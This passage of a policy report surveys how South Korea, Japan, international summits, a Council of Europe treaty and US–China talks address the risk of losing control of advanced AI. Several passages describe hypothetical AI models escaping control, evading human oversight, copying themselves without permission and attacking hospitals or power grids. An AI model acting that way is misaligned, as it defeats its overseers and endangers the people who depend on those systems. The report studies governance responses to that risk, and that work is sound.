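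The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and presents the act as minimal regulation that will earn public trust. Start-ups have complained that its terms are vague and that compliance will cost them more than it costs large companies. The grace period addresses part of this complaint, and the 10²⁶ threshold exempts nearly all start-ups from Article 32. Civil society groups object that the act protects people too little and that its fines will not deter anyone. Their second objection is hard to dispute on loss of control, because the only companies able to train models above the threshold are those the fine would affect least. The order to correct a breach may matter more, because few companies want to defy a ministry in public.

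### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mainly about developing and using AI. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan. The act's principles acknowledge that improper use of AI could help criminals, leak personal data or infringe copyright. The act does not mention a system escaping human control, set a computation threshold or single out frontier models.

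Under Article 7, companies "must" cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing. Prabhakar and colleagues describe a system that relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. If an AI service caused serious harm, officials could investigate, advise the company and publish their findings, but they could not use the act to fine the company or order it to withdraw a model.

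The government had two main reasons for this design. It believed Japan had fallen behind in AI investment and use, and hoped to make the country the most attractive place in the world to develop AI. It also considered existing laws adequate for most harms. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the offender uses AI. Officials preferred to leave the rest to guidelines they could revise as the technology changed.

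Supporters can add that large Japanese companies usually follow official guidance and fear public criticism. Critics reply that this gives the state little influence over foreign developers, which make most of the leading models that Japanese people use. A company in California might care about its reputation in Tokyo, but it would weigh a critical report against the cost of delaying a product worldwide. Existing law also tends to apply after harm has occurred, whereas a rule on loss of control is meant to make developers look for the danger earlier. Under the act, Japanese officials can ask a developer whether it has done so, but they cannot penalise it for failing to answer.

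## What governments have agreed with each other

No international text in force clearly requires a state to prevent loss of control. Governments have jointly acknowledged the danger since 2023, and a Council of Europe treaty may cover part of it. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have so far agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for warnings.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

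On 1 November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models, and said there was potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, but the declaration contains no obligations, no way to check compliance and no penalties.

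At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the firmest promises came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit. They also agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. This last promise is stricter than anything in California's SB 53, but nobody can enforce it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement that mentioned models evading human oversight and copying themselves without permission. China attended the summit but did not sign that statement.

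Later summits paid less attention to the subject. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI and had little on severe risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 took AI's "impact" as its theme. Several companies had published their frameworks by the Paris deadline, and those that were late faced no legal penalty.

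### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Parties to the treaty must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

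The treaty does not name loss of control. A state could still breach it by ignoring the danger, because a model that escaped and shut down a hospital would threaten patients' right to life. How far this argument goes depends on three limits to the treaty's scope:

- **Security.** National defence is outside the treaty, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
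- **Research.** The treaty does not cover systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to companies or to address the risks from companies by other means.

The research clause is better suited to loss of control than the exemption in the EU's AI Act, because the treaty would arguably cover a test that could reach a real hospital's computers. But the clause on companies removes much of this advantage. Companies train nearly all frontier models, and a party to the treaty could decide that voluntary guidelines are enough for them.

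Enforcement is also weak. Parties report on their measures to a conference of all the parties and settle disputes by negotiation, and no court can fine a government for neglecting the treaty.

A state that signs the convention becomes a party only if it also ratifies. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed under President Biden and has not ratified. China has not signed. Anyone who wants to rely on the convention against a particular government can check the Council of Europe's list of ratifications, then read the declaration that government made about companies.

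States also have duties under customary international law, which binds them without a treaty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. A government that knew a laboratory's AI agents were attacking foreign hospitals and did nothing might breach that rule. But governments disagree about how the rule applies to computer networks. It also does little to prevent a first escape, because it covers only what a state knows about, and a first escape usually comes as a surprise.

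### The US–China record

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unenthusiastic about the idea at first, then decided it had little to lose. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement addresses what people should not delegate to a machine, but not the risk of a machine taking control without permission.

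The second round of talks never took place because the Trump administration did not schedule it, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Interest revived after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws. Trump and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University observes that this shifted the subject from the two states' own conduct to a threat they share. The subject also shifted from loss of control to misuse.

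In September, Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Item 7 of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the list published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical White House text that uses "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese text has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's list does not mention that agreement or use the term.

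Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, before the leaders met again, that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

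Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not record Trump's answer to this proposal or mention a session of the dialogue that was due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

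The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved.

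| Date | What the two sides are said to have agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry; remarks by US officials |
| May 2026 | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Bessent's interview |
| September 2026 | The dialogue and the incident channel | Both governments' written accounts |
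| September 2026 | The term "super intelligence" | The White House's account only |
| November 2026 | Guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks and press reports |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

Only two of these seven items appear in both governments' written accounts, and neither is a treaty. If China closed the incident channel, the United States would have no legal claim against it.

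### Why neither side can rely on the other's promise

Suppose that both countries promised to stop training models above some limit. A state that kept training in secret might gain a decisive lead, so each has a reason to cheat and a reason to suspect the other of cheating. Inspections can change the calculation. Say that undetected cheating is worth 10 points to a state, and that getting caught costs it 5, because its rival resumes training and the benefits of the agreement disappear. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*, cheating pays when:

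10 × (1 − *p*) > 5 × *p*, or *p* < 2/3

Inspectors would therefore have to catch a cheater more than two thirds of the time. The numbers are invented, but the required detection rate depends on how much a government expects to gain from cheating. A government that believed a secret model might escape its own control would expect to gain less, so an agreement needs less inspection the more seriously both governments take loss of control. If the prize were worth 2 points instead of 10, a detection rate of 29% would be enough.

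The necessary detection rate may still be hard to reach. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the other's missiles. Counting works badly for AI. Satellites can find a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips' records or to the software itself, and both governments would see that access as a chance for the other to steal secrets.

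A finished model is even harder to track. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up:

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

An AI model fits on a portable drive, so a state that promised to delete a dangerous one could never prove that it had kept no copy. A promise to test models for loss of control would also be hard to verify, because other governments would see only the results that the state chose to share.

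In the same ChinaTalk conversation, held before the May summit, Matt Sheehan had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each side holds back if the other does, or of a hotline that either would use at once. The two governments have since agreed on the channel, but nobody has shown that they would use it promptly. Sheehan preferred technical talks about testing. Such talks need little trust because each country tests its own models for its own reasons, and better Chinese tests would make Americans safer too. Sheehan thinks Chinese laboratories test far less for frontier risks than American ones, partly because complying with their government's other rules takes up their effort. But knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help a laboratory build it, so the two sides would probably have to limit the talks to fairly general methods.

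Governments can also use safety talks to gather intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Critics say China has the same motive. Both sides can gain from such talks, but a delegation that expects the other to pass information to its intelligence services will be careful about what it reveals.

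### Whether shared wording matters

The best evidence that non-binding declarations can influence binding rules comes from Europe. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" reappears word for word in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which is the basis for the Code of Practice's treatment of loss of control. The declaration therefore helped shape what the European Commission can now ask of OpenAI.

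The Seoul commitments have a similar history. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California and the EU later based duties on such documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, but the commitments spread the practice to companies that had none. Legislators could then require something the industry had already accepted.

Defenders of the US–China texts make the more modest claim that they could help stop disputes from escalating. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the September summit, but cited analysts who valued the working groups for this reason. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need to be talking regularly before an emergency. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, China would see an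 attack coming from American servers and might think the US government had ordered it. A warning within the hour could prevent retaliation.

Sceptics reply that an agreed phrase lets leaders take credit for safety without changing anything else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* makes a similar point about the relationship as a whole. The two governments define their shared slogan differently, and the new trade board appears to leave out AI and advanced chips. Their conduct on AI also supports the sceptics. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September while resisting new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, and Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

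The European example does not fully answer this objection, because the EU had a legislature that could turn the Bletchley phrase into law, and no such body has authority over the United States and China. Wording that the two governments agree on can bind a company only if each government writes it into its own rules. The incident channel also depends on those rules, because neither government can warn the other about an escape it has not heard of. No federal AI law requires an American developer to report an escape. China's guidelines on AI emergencies leave out loss of control, so the Chinese government might be just as slow to learn of an escape from a Chinese laboratory.
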